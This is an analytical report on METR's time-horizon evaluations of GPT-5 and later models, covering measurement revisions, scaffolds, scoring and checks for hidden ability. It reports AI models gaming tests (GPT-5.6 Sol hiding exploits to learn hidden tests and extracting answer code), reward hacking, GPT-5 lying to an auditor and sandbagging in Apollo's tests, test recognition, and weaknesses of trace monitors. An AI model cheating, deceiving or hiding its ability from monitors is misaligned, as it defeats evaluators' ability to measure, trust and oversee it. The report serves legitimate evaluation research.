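In January 2026 METR measured the same GPT-5 model again on a revised set of tasks, and the horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, with an interval of 117 to 480 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the group added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because the instructions had been confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The suite grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

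METR also moved its tests to different software, but this explains little of the change. On the new tasks, o3's estimate was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR attributes the revisions mainly to random noise between runs and to the new tasks, which it thinks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The estimates for some models fell instead, including a 57% drop for one version of GPT-4.

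The new GPT-5 figure is inside the interval that METR gave in August 2025, so METR had stated its uncertainty fairly. But a change of 55% is large for an evaluator who needs to know how far a model is from danger. If METR had set its level of concern at three hours, the revision alone would have put GPT-5 over it. The revision also made the step from o3 to GPT-5 larger, at 1.8 times instead of about 1.5 times. METR had used that step in its fourth conclusion to describe how much further progress the argument could cover.

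A correction in March 2026 had the opposite effect. METR's fitting program had contained a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve gives a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut would leave GPT-5 with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 51 minutes. The real cut was probably smaller, since the penalty distorted the horizons of the strongest models most and several newer models had overtaken GPT-5 by then.

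The same work by METR shows that better results can lower a model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and without them it could fall more steeply. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of curve, because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

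These changes are easier to judge against the distance that METR's argument needed:

| GPT-5's 50% horizon | Estimate | How far below 40 hours | How far below, from the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 17.5 times | 9 times |
| January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 11 times | 5 times |
| January 2026, less the largest possible March correction | 2 h 51 min | 14 times | not calculated |

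METR's estimate was therefore too imprecise to rank GPT-5 against a close rival, but it still put the model well below 40 hours. Even the top of the revised interval, eight hours, is only a fifth of that level. The conclusion would be wrong only if METR had underestimated the model by an error several times larger than any of the revisions.

### Objections to the tasks and the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's method provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR had itself admitted. A program scores them, they involve no other people or agents, single mistakes are rarely penalized, and nothing in their environments changes unless the model changes it. METR had also rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model in the original study succeeded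 at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result.

Kwa and colleagues agree that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length. They found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which answers the objection to the trend but not the objection to the level. The GPT-5 argument depends on the level, and there Witkin's point helps METR, which already treats a benchmark score as a rough upper bound on real ability.

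Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers in training. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in METR's suite. Of these, 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of tasks that were themselves public. METR later tested part of this objection by leaving out the 34 of 228 tasks in its revised suite that it counted as having public statements and solutions. This changed the 50% horizons of most models by only 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. Memorised answers would make a model look more able than it is, so they do not weaken a claim that it is not able enough to cause a catastrophe.

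Witkin's strongest criticism is of the human times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional networks, and he calculates that each task had only about three successful attempts. METR also paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But it gave bonuses for succeeding and for finishing fastest. The speed bonus was worth the full hourly rate for the average time that all testers had spent on the task, so testers with a real chance of winning it had little reason to work slowly, though those already far behind had more.

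If the testers did work slowly, the tasks are shorter than METR thinks, and so is GPT-5's horizon. There is better evidence for a similar gap with a different cause, which is unfamiliarity with the code. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to GPT-5's horizon, its 2 hours 17 minutes of contractor work would be about 8 to 27 minutes of work for an engineer who knows the code. A horizon based on contractors' times therefore probably overstates how much of an AI company's own work GPT-5 could take over.

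Other errors understate the horizon. METR ignores the times of people who failed, though their failures suggest that some tasks take longer than the successful times imply. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also raise the estimated task lengths by about 25%. Kwa estimates that choices like these could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, which is still small compared with a gap of 11 or 17 times.

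A more serious worry is that METR holds models to a standard that people do not meet. Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original study, only 286 succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model does better than the human testers. By this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8, and models reach human level around 2026 or 2027, though this forecast is very uncertain.

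Kwa partly answers the critic in a METR post, saying that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. A contractor giving up on an unfamiliar problem is also weak evidence of what a company's research team can do, since the team can get help, take more time and check its own work. To judge the risk of catastrophe, the model's abilities should be compared with what the harmful project would require. Still, the critic is right that a 50% success rate may be less of a handicap than it sounds, and a 40-hour threshold at that rate could be too high if human experts do little better on tasks that long.

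METR's main defence is that it never claimed much precision. Kwa says that people overstate how exact the horizons are, and that the horizons have historically been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. He stands by the long-run rate of growth and what it predicts, and says that these mattered more than "the exact time horizon of any particular model". The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even biased human times would barely change the growth rate. But he passes on a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most long tasks have no human times, a consistent mistake in the estimates could distort how fast progress appeared to be in 2025. In the revised suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

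Witkin's critics also point out that other benchmarks show a similar pattern. In the comments at Transformer, which published his article, he replied that many of those benchmarks use guessed human times, have the same unrealistic tasks, and are targets that AI companies train their models on. He has a point about shared errors, though most of the errors he lists would make models look better than they are.

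The choice of field makes more difference than any of this. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. At those ratios, a model with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only one to three minutes on such work. Such a model would have found any part of rogue replication that required clicking through websites much harder than writing code. The research threat is mostly software, so the main horizon is the right one to use for it.

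### Objections to the curve

The curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with a more flexible curve, using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

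Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's, and it substantially changed horizons in the 2 to 15 minute range. The two curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so this problem barely affects GPT-5's 50% horizon. It could affect GPT-5's 80% horizon more, because that horizon, 26 minutes, falls inside the flat stretch. If 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for a model, its success rate will be similar on both, and a small change in its score could greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 80%.

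Nguyen and Fithian also warn against assuming that the steady relationship continues beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Difficulty might flatten out again or climb steeply. This is a bigger problem for the 40-hour level, which already depends on extrapolation, than for GPT-5's own score.

The 80% horizon has been disputed separately, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguished two meanings of "80% success": success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from all those of that length. Random picks include some very hard tasks, which lower the success rate. In Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on random ones. METR had reported about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR's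 80% figures were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

A METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all the attempts at each length, including those on hard tasks, so its method is closer to the random-pick definition. Moss accepted that he had described the method wrongly, but he still did not accept METR's 80% figures. A statistician who works with METR had also built a statistical model using the random-pick definition, and its 80% horizons for the strongest recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty.

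METR's tests of noise support the view that its 80% horizons are too short. About 80% of its researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three. When METR tried to correct for this noise, the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, including GPT-5, hardly changed, but the 80% horizons rose by perhaps 20%. An underestimate of this kind weakens the safety argument, because GPT-5 would be more reliable on short tasks than METR reported. But even if GPT-5's 80% horizon were twice the published figure, it would be 52 minutes, about a ninth of the 8-hour level.

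## Checking that the score was not too low

All of these figures take GPT-5's passes and failures at face value. But a model can fail a task that it is able to do, because the software around it is clumsy, because it runs out of tokens, or because the task is broken. On an ordinary benchmark, such failures make a model look a little worse than it is. In an inability argument they make it look safer than it is. METR therefore searched for anything that might have lowered GPT-5's score by accident. (Deliberate underperformance needs different checks, because better tools and tasks would not cure it.)

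The most complete numbers come from checks of this kind that METR ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Using a suite of the same size, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for that model, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The two models are similar enough that checks on one are a fair guide to the other.

### Token budgets

METR gives each attempt a fixed number of tokens, which the agent uses for reasoning, commands and code. If that number is too small, the agent may fail simply because it runs out.

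After the runs have finished, METR checks whether the token limit made the score too low. For each of several token counts, it treats every run still going at that point as a failure, calculates the time horizon, and plots the results. If the horizon levels off well before the limit, a higher limit would have added little. A sudden rise at the end is a warning sign, because an agent with too few tokens might "panic", as METR (2026) puts it in a comparison of scaffolds, and submit many of its solutions just before the limit.

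METR accepted that GPT-5 might have done better with a larger budget. According to passages from METR's report that a commentator quoted on its release, the model's success had not completely levelled off as it used more tokens, and jumped more at the end of runs than some other models' did.

At least part of a jump like this has a harmless explanation. METR's scaffold reminds the model to submit its work when it has almost run out of tokens, and a run still counts as a success if the agent submits a correct solution after the reminder. The worrying runs are those in which the agent had to submit something half-finished, and we can't tell from the size of the jump how many of those there were.

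Experience with other models suggests that the loss was small. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, partly because the required interface made the scaffold use more tokens per action. The model made productive use of the budget, but the gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest. In early 2026, METR noticed that Claude Opus 4.5's success had not levelled off inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and in a preliminary measurement the horizon barely changed.

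### Scaffolds

METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and acts again. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and a further set compares the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

METR's scaffolds might hold models back, because AI companies have put far more work into their own coding tools. METR tested this by running GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and comparing the result with its measurement using Triframe, one of its own scaffolds. It then redrew the tasks at random many times, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of these samples. The difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no evidence that Triframe held GPT-5 back. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of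 samples, which is about even.

METR's explanation is that people mostly use these tools interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by addressing a user who wasn't there, for example offering to save its changes to the project's version history.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also did worse in Codex, with an estimated horizon of under an hour. METR also tried a simple scaffold with autocompaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session to free up space. It seemed to do better than Codex but worse than METR's own scaffold, which had been refined much more than the simple one. METR could not run either alternative on exactly the same tasks as its main measurement, so the comparison is rough.

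These tests do not rule out a better scaffold. METR describes its adapted versions of Codex and Claude Code as unpolished, and thinks that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might improve results moderately. It also tested Codex with plain GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's coding variant, which might use the tool much better. The researcher who ran the comparison doubted that this would more than double the time horizon.

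METR also has evidence that the choice of scaffold matters somewhat. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, while Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. When METR (2026) moved its tests to different software, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and METR thought o3 had probably done slightly better with the old scaffold. METR picks a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of development tasks kept separate from the test, so that it doesn't choose whichever scaffold got lucky on the test itself. A company might put in much more effort, spending months adapting a scaffold to its own research. The main evidence against a large gain from such work is that OpenAI told METR it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve GPT-5's performance.

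A score can be too low because the evaluator received a faulty copy of the model. On November 12, 2025, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing, and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. METR produced the results it published on November 19 after this warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after it, although METR says a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Without the warning, METR might have unknowingly reported a score that was too low.

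### Broken tasks and the limits of the suite

Some tasks are unfair because they assume tools that the agent lacks or give ambiguous instructions. In the scaffold comparison, METR found scoring code that rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Faults like these matter more as models improve. Once a model can solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of its remaining failures come from the broken ones. The suite is then saturated, and the model's score stops rising even if its ability keeps improving.

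GPT-5 may have been getting close to the point where the suite had no fair tasks that were too hard for it. But OpenAI reported that METR sorted the model's failures by cause and then decided that at least seven of the unsolved tasks showed real limits on the model's abilities.

The pattern of GPT-5's results also supports this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Broken tasks alone would explain this many failures on mid-length tasks only if a large share of those tasks were broken.

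METR went further with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It read many failed runs by an early version of the model and identified seven tasks that had produced unfair failures. These are not the seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved, which METR treated as proof of that model's limits. When METR removed the unfair tasks to see how much they had distorted the score, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's also rose by about 28%, which would take it from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 55 minutes.

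Both models gained equally, so the faulty tasks had not made the newer one look worse by comparison. But they had made GPT-5 look slightly further from the fixed level of 40 hours, and the argument depends on that distance. METR warns that this procedure is highly biased. Inspecting only failures reveals unfairly hard tasks but misses unfairly easy ones. METR also expected that other unfair failures remained, and that removing them would raise the score somewhat further. The January 2026 revision of the suite raised GPT-5's estimate by about twice as much as this check did, though not all of that rise came from fixing faulty tasks.

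The suite must also be able to register a much better model. To check this, METR constructed an imaginary "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. This overstates what any real agent could have achieved, because it selects the luckiest agent on every task and may include runs that cheated. Still, GPT-5's score was far below the composite's, so the suite could have registered a higher score if GPT-5 had performed better.

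The suite's ceiling was also far below 40 hours. If GPT-5 had been at the dangerous level, METR would have seen from the results that something was badly wrong, but it could not have distinguished a model with a 15-hour time horizon from one with a 40-hour time horizon. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, even with its larger 2026 suite.

### Evidence from longer work

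METR gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells people when and where to go stargazing, and the other was a text adventure game built to a specification. People, rather than a program, scored the results. Both models failed all five attempts at each project, although one of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's stargazing attempts got notably further.

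On the curve implied by its two published horizons, GPT-5 would succeed at about 14% of 20-hour tasks, so it is unsurprising that it failed all ten attempts, five at each of two projects. A dangerous model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve of the same steepness would succeed at about 64% of them. It would almost never fail ten times in a row if its attempts were independent, but repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. If all five attempts at a project always went the same way, the dangerous model would fail both projects about 13% of the time. The failures are therefore evidence against a hidden 40-hour ability, but two projects are too few to rule it out.

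OpenAI's own tests provide a further check, because OpenAI ran them without METR's scaffolds or tasks and had an incentive to get good scores. It found modest gains across its evaluations of AI self-improvement. On two of them, which used machine learning competitions and freelance software jobs, an earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, did better than gpt-5-thinking. The hardest test consisted of 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day and taken a team more than a day to solve. gpt-5-thinking scored 2%, the best of any model. If its abilities were several times greater than METR measured, these tests should have shown some sign of it.

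### How METR scores cheating

Reward hacking creates a different problem, because METR has to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheats. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better score without solving the task as intended. It normally marks such attempts as failures.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor built on GPT-5 searched 385 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27 and decided that 14 were real reward hacks. METR counted these 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures. It had also tested the monitor on known reward hacks by other models, where the monitor caught 95% of them when set to a similar false-alarm rate.

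Cheating that the monitor missed does little to weaken an argument that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, because an unnoticed cheat counts as a success and makes the model look more capable than it is. Rejecting a legitimate solution is a more serious mistake because it makes the model look less capable, so it matters that people reviewed every flagged run and disqualified only unambiguous cases.

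Even a correct verdict of cheating leaves a gap, though. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and METR's practice treats it as though it could not. To see how much this might matter, METR counted every successful reward hack as a legitimate success. The 14 runs raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR then made both generous changes at once, counting the cheating and removing the faulty tasks:

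| Treatment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results | 50% horizon | How far below 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 2 h 42 min | 15 times |
| Without the 7 faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | 12 times |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min | 10 times |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min | 8 times |

With both changes, the 95% interval ran from 2 to 17.4 hours, so even its upper end was less than half of 40 hours. METR judged this still seemed "far from concerning".

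If GPT-5's score were equally sensitive to the two changes, its horizon would rise to about 4 hours 26 minutes. If a better scaffold then doubled that, GPT-5 would reach just under nine hours, which is still less than a quarter of 40 hours. Doubling is the most that METR's researcher thought likely from pairing Codex with the model made for it. This is only a rough stress test, because METR did not measure the combined effect, but even this estimate depends on several generous assumptions that all raise it.

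### When cheating makes the score unusable

In June 2026 the same method failed on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

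METR calculated the horizon in three ways. When it counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. When it excluded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that interval is far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

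The scoring method also determines how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

Counting cheats as successes, the most generous treatment, raised the horizon by a factor of 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and by a factor of at least 24 for Sol. This had been a useful safety check because the upper estimate it gave was still low, but Sol's upper estimate was too high to rule anything out. METR's usual scoring doesn't support the argument for Sol either, because the top of its interval reaches the 40-hour level.

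METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than what it had for GPT-5, because some of it comes from the developer and because an independent measurement is supposed to check the trend, not rely on it. Sol could also be dangerous without surpassing existing models if those models are dangerous.

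METR thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions may affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules might recover some of the lost data. Closing the loopholes would help too, but METR had already fixed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on when it revised the suite in January, and Sol still found ways to cheat on the revised version.

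## Checking whether the model was hiding its ability

All the checks so far assume that gpt-5-thinking was trying to succeed. OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the AI abilities that need early work because they might lead to severe harm.

METR's whole argument depends on an upper limit on the model's ability, and test results can't establish that limit if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A test score alone can't rule this out, because a failure looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or withheld it. Repeating the test doesn't help, since the model could fail deliberately every time. METR's confidence interval doesn't help either, because it covers only random variation in the tasks and attempts.

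### Reading the reasoning traces

METR's most direct evidence about whether the model was trying its best came from the model's reasoning traces. According to OpenAI, METR reviewed 789 runs with an automated monitor based on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from the previous generation. The monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff then read some of the traces themselves.

METR had some reason to expect that a model's reasoning trace would reveal deception. That summer it had given AI systems questions they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and tested whether an automated monitor could tell when a system had used the clue. When a system needed to reason in writing to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough evidence for the monitor to notice. Faking believable results across hundreds of tasks should take a lot of reasoning, so it should leave similar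 evidence. But deliberately failing a single task might take very little reasoning, and a monitor could easily miss it.

Two months after GPT-5's release, METR (2025) published a test of how well its monitors worked. The test used MALT, a collection of 10,919 AI agent runs that METR had labelled for cheating, sandbagging and related behaviour. METR had searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the traces. The best monitor, which used GPT-5, caught 78% of these runs when set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs. At that setting, it would flag about 40 of 789 honest runs for people to check.

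The monitors were noticeably worse at spotting sandbagging when METR hid the reasoning traces from them, so METR's access to GPT-5's traces mattered. But METR used o4-mini to monitor GPT-5, and o4-mini was a weaker monitor, at least for cheating. In one run, the agent blatantly rigged how its work was scored, and o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero out of ten. METR's monitors also missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR found by other methods.

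A weak monitor can still be useful, because only large-scale sandbagging would matter. If gpt-5-thinking had hidden half of its ability, its true horizon would still have been under five hours. To hide a 40-hour horizon, it would have had to fail deliberately in dozens of runs. If it did so in 50 of the runs that the monitor read, and the monitor had only a one in ten chance of catching each, the chance of the monitor missing all 50 would be about 0.5%.

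That calculation assumes that each miss is independent, which is the weakest part of the evidence. If a model can underperform without leaving a sign in one trace, it can probably do the same in the other 49. METR's test can't measure how likely this is, because its examples came from a model following instructions and were often obvious. METR warns that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model, and that transcript monitoring "should likely not be relied on to catch" it. The 789 runs are therefore good evidence against clumsy sandbagging but much weaker evidence against skilled sandbagging.

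Careful human reading does not fully solve this problem. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which examines cases where models misbehaved in tests, reports that traces are often so long and roundabout that they fit many mutually exclusive explanations of the model's behavior. One of its examples is a test in which a model sandbagged only some of the time. If a reader finds no stated plan to underperform, that is some evidence against sandbagging, but the reader can't always tell what led to a particular failure.

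### Traces that METR could not interpret

According to a commentator who quoted METR's report, GPT-5's reasoning traces were generally in readable if abbreviated English, but some were hard to interpret, and METR could not tell whether these contained important reasoning. This is a problem for the whole method, because a model that could reason in a language nobody else understands could plan sabotage without a monitor noticing. METR said that finding hidden reasoning in the traces was one of the things that would make it reassess the model.

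Three months later METR saw the same kind of "non-standard language" in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with limited evidence that it was less common. In one published example, the model's reasoning about whether to reuse known solutions to programming problems included the concern that some might be invalid because of "code illusions". The rough meaning of the phrase is clear from the rest of the sentence, and nothing about it suggests deceit.

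Two later results are mildly reassuring. METR's monitors did about as well as before when METR had a model rewrite the traces to be vaguer or shorter, or to mix several languages. However, the rewriting started from readable text and mostly kept its meaning, so the rewritten traces may not resemble ones that use a private vocabulary a model develops during training.

The other result comes from OpenAI, which added new tests to GPT-5's system card in April 2026. They measured how well a monitor could infer safety-relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and gpt-5-thinking's traces were more informative on average than o3's. OpenAI also found that gpt-5-thinking, like o3, was poor at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. A model that can't shape its reasoning when asked to is less likely to be able to keep a plan out of it. OpenAI ran these tests on its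 own model and used gpt-5-thinking to monitor its own traces, but the results support METR's assumption eight months earlier that the traces were informative enough to be worth reading.

### Recognising the test

OpenAI reports that METR, by reading traces manually, found that gpt-5-thinking sometimes reasoned that it was taking a test and changed its approach depending on the kind of test. The monitor's summary result did not show this. In one run the model correctly identified its task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, but in others it guessed the wrong test or organisation.

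A model can only sandbag selectively if it can tell tests apart from ordinary work. By November, METR expected that models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise a METR task, so it could no longer argue that the model was unable to tell when to hold back. But recognising a test can also raise a model's score, because a model that considers how its work will be graded may try harder or look for a way to cheat. METR's evaluation found plenty of cheating, and a model that cheats to pass a task is not trying to look weak on that task.

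Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked at these questions more directly. For the system card, it ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments designed to tempt a model into covert or deceptive actions. gpt-5-thinking took such actions in about 4% of runs, compared with about 8% for o3. A version of gpt-5-thinking that OpenAI had left without its usual refusals did so in 28%.

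After the system card came out, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* revised the deception rates to 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3, mainly because Apollo had adopted a stricter definition of deception in one environment. GPT-5's rate was still about half of o3's.

In one of Apollo's tests, the rate of deception depended heavily on the instructions. The model had to take measurements and report them to an auditor, and an honest report would lead regulators to shut the organisation down. When its instructions gave it an ordinary goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs. When it was told that the goal was all that mattered, it did so in 21%, and it usually repeated the lie when the auditor followed up. In one run it invented a backup refrigerator to justify a false temperature reading. o3 almost never lied in this test, although it was more deceptive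 overall.

Apollo also reported that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged. In some tests, the model underperformed to avoid having abilities removed, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. This is Apollo's most important result for METR's argument, because it means METR can't assume that a model like GPT-5 would never sandbag. However, METR's software tasks, unlike Apollo's tests, gave the model no obvious reason to underperform. The system card also reports that in the runs where gpt-5-thinking acted covertly, its trace showed deceptive reasoning first, which supports METR's expectation that deception by this model would be visible.

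Apollo used o3 to classify GPT-5's traces and measure how often GPT-5 noticed that it was in a test. It counted "grader awareness" when GPT-5 reasoned about what the environment was for and which behaviour it would reward, and "alignment evaluation awareness" when GPT-5 recognised a test of its honesty or ethics.

| What GPT-5's reasoning showed | All runs | Runs with a covert action |
|---|---|---|
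| Grader awareness | 48.0% | 72.4% |
| Alignment evaluation awareness | 14.4% | 7.2% |

Differences between test environments explain why GPT-5 seems, in the second row, to behave better when it knows that someone is testing its honesty. Some environments produce more awareness of testing than others, and some produce more deception. Within most single environments, runs in which the model noticed an alignment test were no less deceptive than the rest. In one they were more deceptive, apparently because the model reasoned more about the ethical conflict in the runs where it went on to break the rules. The system card had concluded from an earlier version of the analysis, which it called correlational evidence, roughly that awareness of testing improves GPT-5's behavior, but Apollo Research later withdrew that conclusion.

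Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere. Comparing runs within one environment can't settle this, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo suggested more direct experiments, such as making an environment look more or less like a test, or editing the model's reasoning to add or remove the recognition that it is being tested, and then checking whether its behaviour changes.

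### Why METR thought the model could not have faked its results

Besides citing the traces, METR argued, according to OpenAI, that faking the results without detection would have taken an unlikely "step-change", and METR found no sign of one in what it saw or what OpenAI told it. For example, OpenAI said that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. The argument could be called circular, since METR's main evidence that the model was too weak to fake a low score is the low score itself.

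METR gave its fullest reply in November, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Much of its evidence came from earlier models, so deception by the new model could not have affected that part. METR also cited published evidence that agents are bad at hiding their reasoning from monitors. Although similar systems were widely used, it knew of no case where an agent had tried to hide general programming or machine learning ability, or had taken sophisticated steps to hide its reasoning without being told to.

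This reply only helps if earlier models were not hiding their abilities too. There is good reason to think they weren't, at least not on a scale that matters. o3 had been in public use for about 16 weeks when GPT-5 came out, and programmers and companies had a strong incentive to get as much out of it as they could. If o3 had been able to do a week's work without help, it would have had to hide this from customers as well as evaluators.

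That leaves the single step from o3 to GPT-5. Going from o3's horizon of 90 minutes to 40 hours would take about 4.7 doublings. At 2025's fast rate of one doubling every 135 days, that would take about 21 months. GPT-5 would have had to make this progress in the 16 weeks between the two releases and then conceal almost all of it, so METR's "unlikely" seems reasonable. But requiring both the leap and the concealment adds less assurance than it seems to, because a model that had improved this much would probably also be much better at hiding it.

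Other test results make a hidden leap less likely. METR noted in November that OpenAI's benchmark scores showed only a mild improvement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, which METR expected to be quite similar to tasks in the model's training. A model that held back on such tasks during training would presumably have earned less reward, so training should have discouraged holding back. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 also showed only modest gains. Still, judging whether a trend-breaking leap occurred requires knowing how much computing power and what new methods went into the model, and METR could learn that only from OpenAI. The answer to the charge of circularity therefore depends partly on OpenAI's honesty and knowledge.

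The argument is weaker for sabotage than for sandbagging. METR's traces came from its own tests, but a saboteur would do its damage during ordinary work inside OpenAI, which METR did not observe. In November METR reported on 30 runs of scenarios that give a model a chance to commit blackmail, leak information or let a person die. In the scenario where a person could die, an executive who is about to delete the model is trapped and in danger, and the model can cancel the call to emergency services. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took the harmful action in any run. But a model that did so several per cent of the time could easily show no harmful actions in 30 runs, and models that recognise tests might also recognise a scenario this dramatic as one. METR therefore still relied mainly on the model's general unreliability to argue that sabotage was unlikely.

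### What better checks would take

METR did not use rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, but it expected that models closer to dangerous levels would need them. One option it mentioned was stronger fine-tuning, in the hope that rewarding a model for success will stop it from holding back. This requires much deeper access to the model than running it on a set of tasks. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, argues that outside testers, including METR and Apollo, lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

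METR was more open about the limits of its evidence in November than the system card's summary had been in August. It had read only 81 traces from two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A GPT-5 monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms. METR called its evidence weak, said it was "not as confident as we'd like to be", and acknowledged that it might not find direct evidence even if the model was sandbagging. The review of GPT-5 covered almost ten times as many runs, but it used a weaker monitor and could also have missed sandbagging.

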